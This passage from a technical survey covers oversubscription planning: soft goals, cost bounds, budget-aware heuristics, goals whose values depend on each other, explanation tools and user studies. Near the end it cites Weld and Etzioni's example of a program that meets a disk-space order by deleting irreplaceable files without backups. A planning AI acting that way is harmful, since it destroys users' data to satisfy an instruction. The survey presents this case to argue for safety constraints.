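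Keyder and Geffner blame the heuristic used in the translated version for the plans that gave up every soft goal. They also point out that Benton and colleagues had not fixed the order of the *collect* and *forgo* actions. Without a fixed order, a planner with 10 soft goals could end the same plan in more than 3.6 million equivalent ways. LAMA's results support Keyder and Geffner by showing that a classical planner can do well on translated problems, but Benton and colleagues' result shows that the translation can work badly with the wrong heuristic.

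### Searching within a cost bound

Domshlak and Mirkis show why a cost bound requires a different kind of search. In a net-benefit problem, action costs and lost utility add up to a single quantity, so the planner only has to find one shortest path. With a cost bound, it has to find the lowest-cost path to each valuable state, rule out the states whose path exceeds the bound, and choose the most valuable of the rest.

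Some planners with a resource budget use branch and bound. Like SapaPS, they record the best plan so far and discard branches that cannot improve on it, but their estimate also depends on the remaining budget. The estimate *h*(*s*, *r*) is an optimistic estimate of the final utility of a plan that continues from state *s* with *r* units left. The search discards a state if reaching it exceeds the budget, or if *h* is no higher than the utility of the best plan so far. If the search reaches a state again using less of the budget, it reconsiders that state because more of the budget remains. The final plan is optimal as long as *h* never underestimates the utility that can be achieved.

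In one example, a truck can drive from A to B and from B to C, but not back. Two packages are at B, and each is worth 1 if delivered to C. Every action costs 1, and the budget is 4. Delivering one package uses the whole budget because the truck has to drive to B, load it, drive to C and unload it. Delivering both would cost 6.

If the truck drives to B and loads both packages, it has 1 unit left, which is enough to reach C but not to unload anything. An accurate estimate is therefore 0, and the search can discard the state. An estimate that ignores the budget would still be 2, so the search would continue from a state where the truck can't gain any more utility. Relaxed plans have this problem even if the problem description includes the budget, because using up the resource is one of the effects they ignore.

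Domshlak and Mirkis get a better estimate by creating several small, simplified versions of the problem and dividing the utility and action costs among them. How the best plan would divide its budget among these versions is unknown, so an optimistic estimate has to assume the most favorable division. Finding that division is a form of the knapsack problem in which at most one end state is picked from each version, and a state's weight is the lowest cost of reaching it.

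They also look for actions that a plan must include to earn anything. In the truck example, both drives are such actions. The planner can subtract the cost of these actions from the budget at the start, as long as it doesn't count that cost again when the plan uses them. Every plan that earns something and fits the original budget also fits the smaller one, but some plans that earn nothing no longer fit, so the search has fewer states to explore.

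### Lost utility as a second cost

*Oversubscription Planning as Classical Planning with Multiple Cost Functions* (Katz, Keyder and colleagues, 2019) adapts the idea of assigning a cost to forgoing a goal to problems with a cost bound. It gives every action two costs. The primary cost is lost utility, which the planner minimizes. The secondary cost is the original cost in energy, time or money, which must stay within the budget. Forgoing a goal has a primary cost equal to the goal's utility and no secondary cost, while an ordinary action such as driving the truck has only a secondary cost. The planner never adds the two costs, so it needs no exchange rate between them.

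They also propose a version with no *collect* or *forgo* actions, where an action's primary cost is the utility it destroys minus the utility it creates. Taking a photograph worth 3 has a primary cost of −3, and an action that undoes a goal worth 3 has a primary cost of 3. This version adds no actions to the problem, but the planner has to handle negative costs, which many classical methods cannot do.

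Both versions allow a planner to use heuristics from classical planning. Katz and colleagues tested two of them within branch and bound. LM-cut looks for sets of actions from which every plan must use at least one, and merge-and-shrink builds a simplified map of the problem by grouping states together. The baseline was a "blind" estimate, which always assumes that the plan can still achieve the maximum utility. They created test problems from past competitions, with budgets set to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the lowest known cost of achieving all the original goals. The table shows how many problems each method solved optimally within 30 minutes:

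| Estimate | 25% budget | 50% budget | 75% budget | 100% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 1,190 | 897 | 748 | 651 |
| LM-cut | 1,139 | 862 | 701 | 615 |
| Merge-and-shrink with *forgo* actions | 1,090 | 829 | 694 | 624 |
| Merge-and-shrink with negative costs | 1,092 | 831 | 695 | 620 |

The blind estimate solved the most problems at every budget. Merge-and-shrink gave more accurate estimates, but in several domains it often could not finish building its map in time. It also used only the initial budget, not the amount remaining at each point in the search. LM-cut ignored the budget. Classical heuristics can run on these problems, but the experiment does not show that they help.

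*A∗ Search and Bound-Sensitive Heuristics for Oversubscription Planning*, by Katz and Keyder, gives an example of why the budget matters when estimating how much value a plan will lose by dropping goals. An agent stands at one end of a row of three locations. Visiting each of the other two is worth 10, and each move costs 1. An estimate that ignores the budget is always 0, because the agent could visit both locations with unlimited moves. The true loss is 20 with a budget of 0, 10 with a budget of 1, and 0 with a budget of 2.

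Katz and Keyder adapt two classical heuristics to take the remaining budget into account. One estimates the cost of a set of goals by its most expensive member. In the adapted version, the planner ignores any action that it could not reach and carry out within the budget. With a budget of 1, it rules out visiting the farther location, so it can only forgo that goal at a cost of 10.

The other is merge-and-shrink. For each state on its simplified map, the planner stores a list of budgets with the estimated loss for each, and looks up the right entry during the search. Exact figures would take too long to compute, since finding the shortest path under a limit on a second quantity is NP-hard even on a simplified map. The planner therefore uses estimates that may be too low but are never too high, which keeps the final plan optimal.

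Katz and Keyder also replace branch and bound with A∗, the standard algorithm for finding a shortest path using an estimate. A∗ keeps a queue of states and always extends the one with the lowest sum of utility lost so far and estimated further loss. It discards any state that exceeds the budget. If two routes reach the same state, it can discard one only if the other loses no more utility and uses no more of the budget. The first complete plan to reach the front of the queue is optimal, provided the estimate of further loss is never too high.

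Changing the algorithm made little difference by itself. With blind estimates, A∗ solved 1,182, 892, 743 and 658 problems at the four budgets, compared with 1,190, 897, 748 and 651 for branch and bound. This is expected because the original actions have no primary cost, so until the planner starts to give up goals, a blind A∗ search gives every state within the budget the same score and has to work through most of them. But A∗ lets planners use classical techniques for skipping redundant parts of the search, which earlier methods for oversubscription planning could not use.

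The adapted heuristics guided the search much better than comparable heuristics that ignored the budget. Katz and Keyder report that A∗ with the adapted heuristics was competitive with the best earlier heuristic searches for optimal oversubscription planning, and often outperformed them.

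## Goals whose value depends on other goals

Every method described so far adds up fixed goal values. In *Planning with Goal Utility Dependencies*, Do, Benton and colleagues (2007) argue that this assumption fails in many real problems, because a goal's value can depend on which other goals the plan achieves. In those problems, a planner that adds fixed values may optimize for preferences that differ from the user's.

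Benton gives three everyday examples. A left shoe is worth nothing without the right one, so the two goals are complements. A second car adds less value than the first, because each can partly substitute for the other. A hotel reservation in Hawaii is useful only to someone who also has a ticket there, so its value is conditional.

Planning problems also include goals whose values depend on each other. Russell and Holden (2010), in *Handling Goal Utility Dependencies in a Satisfiability Framework*, suggest that an image and a rock sample from the same site should be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. They also describe a buyer who wants one set of chairs and would be worse off with two because the extra chairs get in the way. Russell, in *Automated planning with goal utility dependencies within a satisfiability framework*, adds that shops are likely to sell more when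 complementary products arrive at the same time.

Suppose the rover's scientists want to compare the rocks at locations 1 and 2, so getting both images earns a bonus of 4, making the pair worth 10 instead of 6. With 8 units of energy, the additive planner kept Image1 and Sample1, together worth 8, and dropped Image2 and Sample3. With the bonus, the best plan takes both images and drops both samples. With 16 units, the additive planner dropped Image2, but every best plan now includes both images and drops one of the samples.

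Changing the fixed values does not reproduce the scientists' preferences. If each image is worth 5, the two images have the right total of 10, but Image1 with Sample1 also rises to 10. The planner then scores both pairs equally, although the scientists prefer the two images.

### Values for groups of goals

Do and colleagues represent such preferences with generalized additive independence (GAI), a model that they took from earlier work on utility by Bacchus and Grove. The designer lists groups of goals, which may overlap, and attaches a value *f* to each group. The utility of a set of achieved goals *G*′ is then

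u(G′) = Σ f(Gₖ), summed over every group Gₖ that lies wholly inside G′.

A group's value counts only if the plan achieves every goal in the group. The rover example has four single-goal groups, worth 3 for each image and 5 for each sample, and a fifth group, {Image1, Image2}, worth 4. A plan that achieves only the two images earns 3 + 3 + 4 = 10. If the designer lists only single-goal groups, the model reduces to additive utility.

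Benton's three cases differ only in the numbers. The values below are invented for illustration:

| Goals | First alone | Second alone | Value of the group | Total for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left shoe, right shoe | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| First car, second car | 10 | 10 | −6 | 14 |
| Flight, hotel | 8 | 0 | 5 | 13 |

The single values show that the hotel depends on the flight, since the flight is worth something alone and the hotel is not. The group value for the two does not record this direction. A UCP-network, another way of writing down utilities, shows it with an arrow from the flight to the hotel, and gives the hotel one value for plans with the flight and another for plans without it. *Method for solving model-based planning with goal utility dependencies* (Do, 2009), a patent application, describes GAI as the more general model, into which software can translate UCP-networks.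 A designer could also use groups to make the value of every goal conditional on a safety requirement.

Which goals the planner keeps depends on how the goals are grouped as well as on the values assigned to them. If the bonus of 4 went to an image and a sample from the same site, as in Russell and Holden's example, the rover with 8 units would keep Image1 and Sample1, as it did under the additive model.

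### How many numbers the model needs

A drawback of dependent utilities is the number of values someone has to supply. A complete table needs one for every subset of the goals, or 16 for the rover and more than a million for 20 goals. Russell and Holden argue that GAI needs far fewer when the groups are few and small. With 20 goals, one value for each goal and each pair makes 210, and most pairs will not need one.

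An earlier system from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory shows that even small groups of goals can be hard to get right. In *An Optimization Framework for Interdependent Planning Goals*, Estlin and Gaines (2002) attached rewards to individual goals and to combinations, and added up the rewards of every combination that a plan completed. The value of a measurement depends on the data already collected, so they wanted to specify these rewards in each new problem rather than in the permanent description of the rovers. A data-analysis program proposed the goals and assigned the rewards.

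One example from Estlin and Gaines has four observations of the same area, worth 12, 15, 10 and 12, with a bonus of 60 for completing all four, which raises the value of the set from 49 to 109. The example also includes three spectrometer readings of one type of rock, each worth 10, with a penalty of 5 for every pair. Two readings are therefore worth 10 + 10 − 5 = 15, and three are worth 30 − 15 = 15, so the third adds nothing. Estlin and Gaines write that more than one reading is worth less than a single reading, but by their formula it is worth more.

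Suppose the scientists want one reading and further readings add no value. A penalty of 10 per pair gives the right total for two readings, but three readings contain three pairs, so their total falls to zero. The designer has to add a value of 10 for the group of three, then −10 for each group of four, and the pattern continues for every larger group. For 20 interchangeable readings, the GAI formula needs over a million numbers to express this preference. Using small groups therefore keeps the model short only for some preferences, and even a simple preference can be an exception.

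An extra goal sometimes lets the planner go back to summing fixed values. Benton points out that if all the group values are positive, the designer can replace each group with a dummy goal that becomes true when the plan has achieved the whole group. The rover would get a fifth goal, "both images", worth 4. Similarly, a goal that becomes true after any one reading could carry the full value of 10, while the readings themselves carry none.

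Negative values are harder to handle because the planner has no reason to achieve a dummy goal that lowers its score. Keyder and Geffner's method for penalties instead rewards the plan if at least one of the two goals is unmet at the end. But a relaxed plan can keep that reward even after achieving both goals, because the condition was true at the start and stays true. Its estimate therefore leaves out the penalty. Benton makes the same general criticism of relaxed-plan estimates, which are based on the lowest-cost way to reach each goal and ignore whether the combination is worth having.

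### Adding one goal at a time

Estlin and Gaines built their method into ASPEN, the laboratory's planning and scheduling system. The method starts with a plan for the mandatory goals and adds the optional goal that raises the total reward most. If the new goal creates a conflict, such as two activities that need the same resource, ASPEN tries to repair the plan by moving, adding or deleting activities. After a set number of attempts, it returns to the best valid plan found so far and continues from there. With a small probability, it picks the next goal at random instead of the best one, so that it does not keep trying a goal it cannot achieve.

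This method can easily miss a bonus, because the bonus affects the choice only when the plan already contains all but one of the goals in the group. With 8 units of energy, the rover's best first choice appears to be a sample worth 5, since each image alone is worth only 3. That leaves too little energy for both images, and ASPEN would need a random choice or a lucky repair to find them. Estlin and Gaines recognize that considering one goal at a time is a weakness and suggest looking further ahead.

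### Groups in an integer program

Do and colleagues built two planners for dependent utilities. The first, iPUD, turns the planning problem into an integer program. Each changeable feature of the world becomes a network. For the rover's position, the network has a node for each location and an arc for each drive, and the program repeats this network for every time period. A plan consists of one path through each network, and constraints keep the paths consistent.

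To handle dependent goals, iPUD first removes the constraints that make goals compulsory. It then adds one yes-or-no variable for each group. Let *y*₁ and *y*₂ equal 1 if the plan ends with Image1 and Image2 respectively, and 0 otherwise. The variable *z* for the pair must satisfy

z ≥ y₁ + y₂ − 1, z ≤ y₁, z ≤ y₂.

If the rover takes both images, the first inequality forces *z* to be 1. If either image is missing, one of the other inequalities forces *z* to be 0. The program then maximizes the sum of each group's value times its variable, minus the cost of the actions, so the pair adds 4*z* to the total.

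The upper limits are needed because the solver could otherwise set *z* to 1 and add the bonus with no images. For a pair of substitutes, the lower limit prevents the solver from setting the pair's variable to 0 to avoid the penalty for having both.

iPUD's drawback is that someone has to fix the number of time periods in advance. It finds the plan with the highest net benefit for that number, but a longer plan may be better. Suppose each unit of energy used cancels one unit of utility, and the rover can take an image and a sample in the same period. With three periods, no plan has a net benefit above zero. With four, the rover can drive to location 1, collect the image and the sample, drive to location 2 and take the other image. This plan earns 15 units of utility and uses 11 units of energy, for a net benefit of 4.

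### Groups in the estimate

The second planner, SPUDS, keeps the search method of SapaPS but changes the estimate of how much more a plan can gain. Do and colleagues report that SPUDS handles larger problems much better than iPUD, although, unlike iPUD, it does not guarantee an optimal plan within a fixed length.

Like SapaPS, SPUDS builds a relaxed plan in every state and labels each action with the goals that depend on it. At the rover's starting point, this plan contains separate drives from location 0 to each of the three rocks. It costs 22 units because it does not use the shorter drive from location 1 to location 2.

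The drive to location 1 serves both Image1 and Sample1, while the drive to location 2 serves only Image2 and the drive to location 3 only Sample3. The labels capture shared costs, such as the drive to location 1, but not shared value, such as the bonus that Image1 and Image2 share.

The new step is a small integer program that picks the most profitable part of the relaxed plan. It has a yes-or-no variable for each action, each goal and each group. If it selects a goal, it must also select every action that serves that goal, and it counts a group's value exactly when it selects all the members. For the rover, with energy and utility again counted one for one, some of the options are:

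| Goals selected | Utility with bonus | Cost in relaxed plan | Estimated net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image1, Sample1 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Image1, Image2 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Image1, Sample1, Image2 | 15 | 13 | 2 |
| All four | 20 | 22 | −2 |

The estimate is therefore 2. SapaPS, which ignores the bonus, would remove Image2 because it is worth 3 and its own actions cost 5. Its estimate would then be zero, and its search would stop. SPUDS continues, and once the rover is at location 1, the new relaxed plan uses the short drive to location 2. Including the 4 units already spent, the estimate for the whole plan rises to the correct net benefit of 4.

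The integer program contains only the actions in one relaxed plan, so the planner can solve one in every state, which would be impractical if the program covered the full planning problem. The patent application illustrates the method with a commercial printer, where the goals are print jobs and the costs include toner and wear on the machine. The group values in this example come from the prices customers offer, since the price for a set of related jobs may differ from the sum of the separate prices.

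The estimate of 2 is below the true value, so SPUDS, like SapaPS, can discard the best plan. Benton also describes estimates that are never too low. One subtracts only the largest amount that any single goal in the set requires. For all four of the rover's goals, that is the 9 units for Sample3, so the estimate is 20 − 9 = 11. This preserves the guarantee of an optimal plan, but an estimate so far above 4 rules out few alternatives.

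Another of Benton's estimates counts how many times a plan uses each action and ignores the order. It requires the rover to leave each location as often as it enters, except where it starts and ends, so unlike in a relaxed plan, the rover cannot be in several places at once. However, the estimate can include a round trip between locations 1 and 2 without any drive from location 0 to reach them. That trip costs 4 units and the real route costs 6, so the three nearer goals appear to cost 9 and the estimate is 6. To save time, Benton's planner also allows fractions of an action, which can raise the estimate further but never makes it too low.

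### Groups as weighted clauses

Russell and Holden's planner, MSATPLAN, uses a solver for weighted partial Max-SAT. A Max-SAT problem consists of clauses, which are statements like "A or B or not C" about variables that can be true or false. The solver must satisfy all the hard clauses. Each soft clause has a weight, and the solver looks for the solution whose violated soft clauses have the smallest total weight.

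MSATPLAN creates a variable for every fact and every action at each time step. Hard clauses encode the rules of planning, for example that an action can happen only if its preconditions hold and that conflicting actions cannot happen together. Each possible action also has a soft clause that is violated if the action happens, and the clause's weight is the action's cost. A plan that drives from location 0 to location 1 violates one of these clauses, which adds 4 to the total weight of violated clauses.

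For the goals, Russell and Holden use a version of GAI that gives each group a complete table of values. The table for the two images contains 0 for neither image, 3 for either one alone and 10 for both, so it includes the single values as well as the bonus. MSATPLAN subtracts each entry from the highest value in the table to find the utility missed, and turns the result into the weight of a clause:

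| Images at the end | Utility | Utility missed (weight) | Clause that this outcome violates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 10 | Image1 or Image2 |
| Image1 only | 3 | 7 | Not Image1, or Image2 |
| Image2 only | 3 | 7 | Image1, or not Image2 |
| Both | 10 | 0 | Not Image1, or not Image2 |

Every outcome violates exactly one of the four clauses, so the solver counts the missed utility once. This resembles Keyder and Geffner's penalty for forgoing a goal, but it applies to a whole group of goals. Each sample is its own group, and missing it adds a weight of 5.

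The null plan violates a total weight of 10 + 5 + 5 = 20. The plan for the three nearer goals violates 16, with 11 from action costs and 5 from Sample3. The difference of 4 is its net benefit, so minimizing the violated weight is the same as maximizing net benefit. Like iPUD, MSATPLAN guarantees the best plan only up to a fixed number of time steps.

Russell and Holden also had to add hard clauses to the encoding they started from. That encoding required every goal to be true at the end, so it did not matter whether the solver could mark an achieved goal as false. With soft goals, a buyer's planner could acquire two sets of chairs and mark one as missing to avoid the loss of utility. The added clauses allow a goal to be false at the end only if the plan has not achieved it.

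They suggest that MSATPLAN or iPUD could also improve Smith's orienteering method, in which each city on the map offers a fixed prize. If goals depend on each other only within the same city, either planner could calculate the value of visiting that city. The rover's bonus would not fit this scheme, because its two images are at different locations.

### Utilities over whole states

The planner in *Symbolic Search for Oversubscription Planning* (Speck and Katz, 2021) accepts any efficiently computable utility function that assigns a non-negative whole number to each final state. The designer does not have to divide the goals into groups. The planner stores the function as a decision diagram, which is like a flow chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in a number. If there are 20 interchangeable readings and one is enough, the diagram checks each reading in turn and gives a value of 10 at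 the first yes. This takes 20 questions, compared with more than a million values in the GAI formula. Other functions can still produce enormous diagrams.

In one example, the utility is 2*x* + *xy*, where *x* and *y* are each 1 if the corresponding fact is true and 0 otherwise. The first fact is worth 2, and the second adds 1 only if the first is also true, just as a hotel booking is useful only with a flight. Each action costs 1. With a budget of 1, the planner can make either fact true but not both, so it chooses the first for a utility of 2. With a budget of 2, it can achieve both for a utility of 3.

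The search works with whole sets of states, also stored as decision diagrams. When every action costs 1, it finds all the states reachable with one action, then all the new states reachable with two, and so on. After each round, it combines the new set with the utility function to find the most valuable states. It stops when it reaches the cost bound, runs out of new states or finds a state with the highest possible utility. The plan is optimal because the search has either examined every state reachable within the bound or found one that no other state can beat. It also has the lowest cost of any optimal plan, because the search reaches states in order of cost.

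This method needs no estimate of what a plan can still gain, so it avoids the errors that dependent goals cause in relaxed plans. *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* (Speck, 2022) gives this as a main reason for using symbolic search on richer planning problems, for which good heuristics are hard to design.

Speck and Katz tested two versions of their planner on 1,667 problems from past competitions, each with four budgets. The versions solved 3,929 and 3,922 of the 6,668 cases. The best planner that examined states individually, A∗ with a blind estimate, solved 3,524. A∗ with Katz and Keyder's two budget-aware heuristics solved 3,485 and 3,312. These totals support exhaustive symbolic search for oversubscription planning in general, but they do not separately measure its performance on problems with dependent goals.

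## Leaving the choice to a person

Every planner described so far needs someone to supply utilities before it starts. Smith (2012), in *Planning as an Iterative Process*, argues that people often cannot do this. In his example, scientists and engineers met each Martian night during the first year of NASA's Mars Exploration Rover mission to decide what a rover should do the next day. The geologists, atmospheric scientists and biologists wanted to visit different places and take different measurements. At first they had no clear idea of what the rover could achieve, what their goals should be or how much each goal was worth. They worked this out by proposing options and examining them.

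Smith expects that questioning the scientists directly would annoy them and converge very slowly. They may be unaware of some of their preferences, and what they want depends on the rover's resources and changes as they make discoveries. In practice they choose parts of a plan to keep or change. For instance, they might keep three activities but insist that one happen before 4 p.m. Smith therefore wants planners to take part from the beginning, offering several substantially different plans and answering questions such as why a plan leaves out a goal.

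### Which goals conflict

In *A new approach to plan-space explanation*, Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues propose that when someone asks why an oversubscription plan leaves out a goal, the answer should list the goals that achieving it would exclude. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) builds this into a web tool that uses no utilities. The person selects some goals to enforce, the planner looks for any plan that achieves them within the cost bound, and the person asks questions about the plan before selecting again.

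The answers come from minimal conflicts. A set of soft goals is a minimal conflict if no valid plan achieves all of them, but removing any one goal leaves an achievable set. Achieving the goals in *X* rules out achieving all those in *Y* exactly when no plan achieves *X* ∪ *Y*. Adding goals to an unachievable set never makes it achievable, so the minimal conflicts determine every such exclusion.

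With 8 units of energy, the rover has two minimal conflicts. One is Sample3, which it cannot achieve even as its only goal, and the other is the pair Sample1 and Image2. The rover can achieve Image1 along with either goal in the pair. All three together are not a minimal conflict because they contain the pair.

Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, also compute the minimal sets of goals that a person could give up to make the rest achievable. Such a set must include at least one goal from every conflict. For the rover, the results at different budgets are:

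| Energy | Minimal conflicts | Minimal sets to give up |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | {Sample3}; {Sample1, Image2} | {Sample3, Sample1}; {Sample3, Image2} |
| 11 | {Sample3, Image1}; {Sample3, Sample1}; {Sample3, Image2} | {Sample3}; {Image1, Sample1, Image2} |
| 16 | {Sample1, Image2, Sample3} | {Sample1}; {Image2}; {Sample3} |
| 18 | None | None |

Suppose the rover has 8 units and the current plan collects Image1 and Sample1. If a scientist asks why the plan leaves out Image2, the answer is that adding it would mean dropping Sample1, though Image1 could stay. Sample3 is left out because no plan can include it. If the rover has 16 units and a plan for everything except Image2, adding that image would mean giving up one of the two samples. Scientists who want to compare the images can make that exchange without assigning a numerical value to the comparison.

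At 11 units, Sample3 conflicts with every other goal. Eifler, Brandao and colleagues argue in *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful* that people may change their minds about a goal when they learn that it excludes many others, so optimizing once with fixed utilities makes no sense in such cases.

The analysis does not distinguish a safety requirement from any other soft goal. Suppose someone wants the rover to finish with at least 2 of its 8 units in reserve and enters this as a soft goal. The current plan takes Image1 and keeps the reserve. If a scientist asks why the plan leaves out Sample1, the answer is that including it would mean giving up the reserve, which makes the reserve look like something to trade for a rock sample. Eifler and Hoffmann's tool also lets someone make a requirement hard in every round. If the reserve were hard, the answer would be that no plan can include Sample1.

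### Whether the explanations help

Eifler and Hoffmann tested their tool on six planning researchers at Saarland University, who knew the method but not the test problem. The problem involved two trucks, each with 3 units of fuel, and 11 desirable properties of a plan, such as delivering a certain package or avoiding a certain road. One delivery was compulsory. Each property had a value from 1 to 3, and the participants had up to ten rounds to find a plan with the highest total value.

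The three researchers who could ask questions all reached 9, in 6.3 rounds on average. Of the three who could not, one quit after five rounds, and the other two used all ten and averaged 8.5. Including the one who quit lowers the average to 7.3. Even the participants with explanations stopped well short of the maximum, which Eifler and Hoffmann give as 14. They call the study small and preliminary. Almost everyone began by selecting goals that no plan could achieve together, and at that time the tool could not yet explain such a failure.

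*Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, 2022) reported a much larger study with paid online participants. The researchers collected 100 runs on each of three problems, half with explanations and half without, and paid a bonus for higher utility. Participants had up to 30 minutes per problem.

| Problem | Source of conflicts | Properties | Minimal conflicts | Advantage with explanations |
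|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's Afternoon | Opening and pick-up times | 13 | 25 | Significant throughout |
| Transport | Fuel | 15 | 37 | Significant from 15 minutes |
| Rovers | Energy and time windows | 14 | 102 | Not significant |

Explanations helped least on the problem with the most conflicts, although three problems are too few to show that the number of conflicts was the reason. Experience with the tool also seemed to matter. On the rover problem, the advantage from explanations was larger among people who had already worked on another problem, but still not statistically significant.

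The comparison may favor explanations because Eifler and colleagues excluded people who had access to them but never asked a question, and had no equivalent way to remove less engaged people from the other group. Both studies also gave participants fixed values to add up, which an ordinary oversubscription planner could have done for them. Eifler and Hoffmann acknowledge that this contradicts their assumption that people cannot state their preferences as a utility function. The results therefore support the claim that explanations help people understand conflicts, but participants did not have to work out their own preferences.

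### When there are too many conflicts

The number of minimal conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of goals. Suppose 20 goals each use 1 unit of a resource, no unit can serve two goals, and only 10 units are available. Every set of 11 goals is then a minimal conflict, and there are 167,960 such sets.

*RADAR-X* (2020) describes a planning interface in which a person suggests actions for the plan. The system can present the conflicts among these actions one by one for the person to resolve, but finding them can take a lot of computation. It can instead offer the largest achievable subsets to choose from. For the rover with 8 units, the options would be Image1 with Sample1 or Image1 with Image2. Such options are easier to read than a list of conflicts, but there can also be exponentially many of them, since each is what remains after giving up one of the minimal sets in the table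 above.

Fouilhé and colleagues respond by selecting and summarizing the conflicts. To explain why a goal is missing, it is enough to show one conflict between that goal and the goals already in the plan. In the example with 20 goals, the statement that the budget covers any ten could replace the whole list of conflicts. The researchers use a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, to interpret people's questions and put the answers into everyday words. Separate algorithms find the plans and conflicts.

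They tested this with 131 online participants on a family-scheduling problem with 19 goals, 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal sets of goals to give up. One group asked the language model questions in a chat, while the other chose from a fixed list of questions and got answers in a fixed format. Participants had up to 15 minutes. The chat group reached an average utility of 20.8 out of a possible 27, and the other group reached 20.5, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only about one person in seven in either group found the best selection. The chat group, however, rated the explanations as more helpful.

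The language model interpreted 91 of 100 sampled questions correctly, but Fouilhé and colleagues did not measure whether its summaries were accurate. They also computed all the conflicts in advance because it takes a lot of time. That works for a fixed list of goals, but not if people keep adding goals as they plan, as Smith expects.

### When nobody is available to ask

A robot may discover a new goal when it cannot contact anyone. Floyd, Roberts and Aha, in *Hybrid Goal Selection and Planning in a Goal Reasoning Agent*, describe a middle course in which a supervisor gives the robot some preferences beforehand and the robot estimates the rest. The supervisor does not assign values to individual goals but can say how much four factors matter: time, the robot's safety, information and humanitarian help. Each type of goal has an expected effect *f* on each factor, which is 1 if it helps, −1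 if it harms and 0 otherwise. The robot estimates a goal's utility as

U = C₁f₁p₁ + C₂f₂p₂ + … + Cₙfₙpₙ,

where *p* is the weight that the supervisor gave a factor and *C* is a constant. If the supervisor gave no weight, the robot can ignore the factor or assume a fixed value. The supervisor's orders are usually hard goals, and the goals that the robot sets itself are soft. A net-benefit planner then chooses among the soft goals as it plans.

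Suppose all the constants are 1 and the supervisor gives time a weight of 0.5 and humanitarian help a weight of 0.9, but gives the robot's safety no weight. Disposing of a dangerous device costs time but helps both people and the robot's safety. If the robot ignores factors without a weight, its estimate is −0.5 + 0.9 = 0.4, so it considers the goal. A detour around a damaged path costs time and helps only the robot's safety, so its estimate is −0.5 and the robot rejects it. Floyd and colleagues mention that a supervisor who foresees no danger may leave out safety. The robot then acts as if the supervisor doesn't care about safety, even when an unexpected danger makes it important.

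Their simulated supervisor gave between zero and four of the weights, each only as low, medium or high, and had no contact with the robot until the mission ended. The score was the true utility of the soft goals achieved, minus penalties for actions and for failing the supervisor's order. Over 25 experiments of 1,000 missions each, the average totals were:

| Method | Average total |
|---|---|
| Estimate utilities and choose goals while planning | 30,693 |
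| Select only high-utility goals, then plan for all of them | 4,136 |
| Treat every goal as hard | 2,375 |
| Pursue only the supervisor's order | −3,442 |

These results support choosing goals during planning, because the robot could pick up a less valuable goal when reaching it took few resources. They are weaker evidence of how well the robot copes with missing preferences. Floyd and colleagues did not test a robot that knew all the weights, so we don't know how much the missing weights affected its performance. The simulated supervisor's true preferences also followed the same formula as the robot's estimates, and a real person's might not.

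### Marking requirements as hard or soft

People may find it easier to say which requirements are essential than to give each one a weight. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *U-Define* that their earlier planning system had a slider for how strictly to enforce each rule, but users struggled to choose a value and to understand its effect. In U-Define, users instead write each requirement in ordinary language and mark it as hard or soft. A language model, GPT-4, then proposes three plans. Formal verification software checks the hard requirements, and another language model rates how well each plan meets the soft ones.

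Twelve people each planned a family vacation, a wedding or a dinner party. Everyone tried four versions of the system in random order: one with both hard and soft requirements, one with only soft, one with only hard and one with neither. They rated the version with both higher than the version with neither for performance, usefulness and satisfaction. They also found it more useful and satisfying than the hard-only version. They made fewer corrections with it than with the soft-only version, but their ratings of the two did not differ significantly.

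Nine participants began with the hard requirements and then adjusted the soft ones. Five made a soft preference hard after seeing a plan that did not satisfy it. This fits Smith's argument, since these five decided how strict to be only once they had a plan to react to. Participants tolerated missed preferences but not missed hard requirements, and one called a repeated failure to check a single hard rule "a deal breaker".

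In a second study, six professionals used the system for tasks from their own work, including a construction schedule and a grant budget. They relied mostly on hard requirements but had trouble remembering and entering them all, because they followed many of them without thinking. Four simplified their tasks as a result. The verification software also could not express some rules, such as spending limits and the time needed to obtain a permit. An important requirement can therefore go unprotected because the person forgot to enter it or because the system cannot check it.

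The studies had 18 participants in total and mostly self-reported outcomes, so they provide stronger evidence that people like having the distinction than that it leads to better plans. U-Define can also still offer a plan that breaks a requirement the user marked as hard. Lee and colleagues rank the three plans by the number of hard requirements they violate and show all of them with their violations listed, and the user can choose any of them.

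## Keeping safety requirements out of the trade-off

U-Define lets the user choose a plan that breaks a hard requirement, but Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, argue that some conditions are so hazardous to break that the planner should refuse an order rather than break one. The idea comes from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, in which a robot must obey people unless obeying would injure someone. In one of their examples, a user tells a program to bring disk use below 90%, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable files without backing them up.

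A utility function could also protect the files, by giving them a high value. Weld and Etzioni object to this mainly on computational grounds. Once outcomes have values, the planner must look for the best plan instead of any acceptable one, and in the worst case it has to examine every plan, whereas a constraint only rules plans out. This objection is weak for a partial satisfaction planner, which is looking for the best plan anyway. Their claim about priority, that no order justifies the breach, still applies. The simplest way to build that priority into a planner is to make the requirement a constraint instead of assigning it a utility, since even a very large utility can be traded off against others.

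### Conditions to protect and conditions to restore

Weld and Etzioni define two kinds of constraint. No step of the plan may violate a *dont-disturb* condition, while a *restore* condition may be violated temporarily as long as it holds again when the plan ends.

Let W₀ be the state at the start and Wⱼ the state after the *j*-th of *n* actions. The plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every instance of C,

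C holds in W₀ ⇒ C holds in Wⱼ, for every j from 1 to n.

For the disk, C is "file *f* is on tape or still exists", with one instance per file. Deleting a file that has no backup makes that file's instance false.

Because the definition refers to the starting state, the planner does not have to fix violations that already exist. If a user wants certain files kept private and one of them is already public, the planner may leave it public. Dont-disturb constraints also can never contradict each other, because a plan that does nothing satisfies them all. A designer using ordinary rules about what must be true, by contrast, could write an impossible combination without noticing, and no algorithm can detect every such case.

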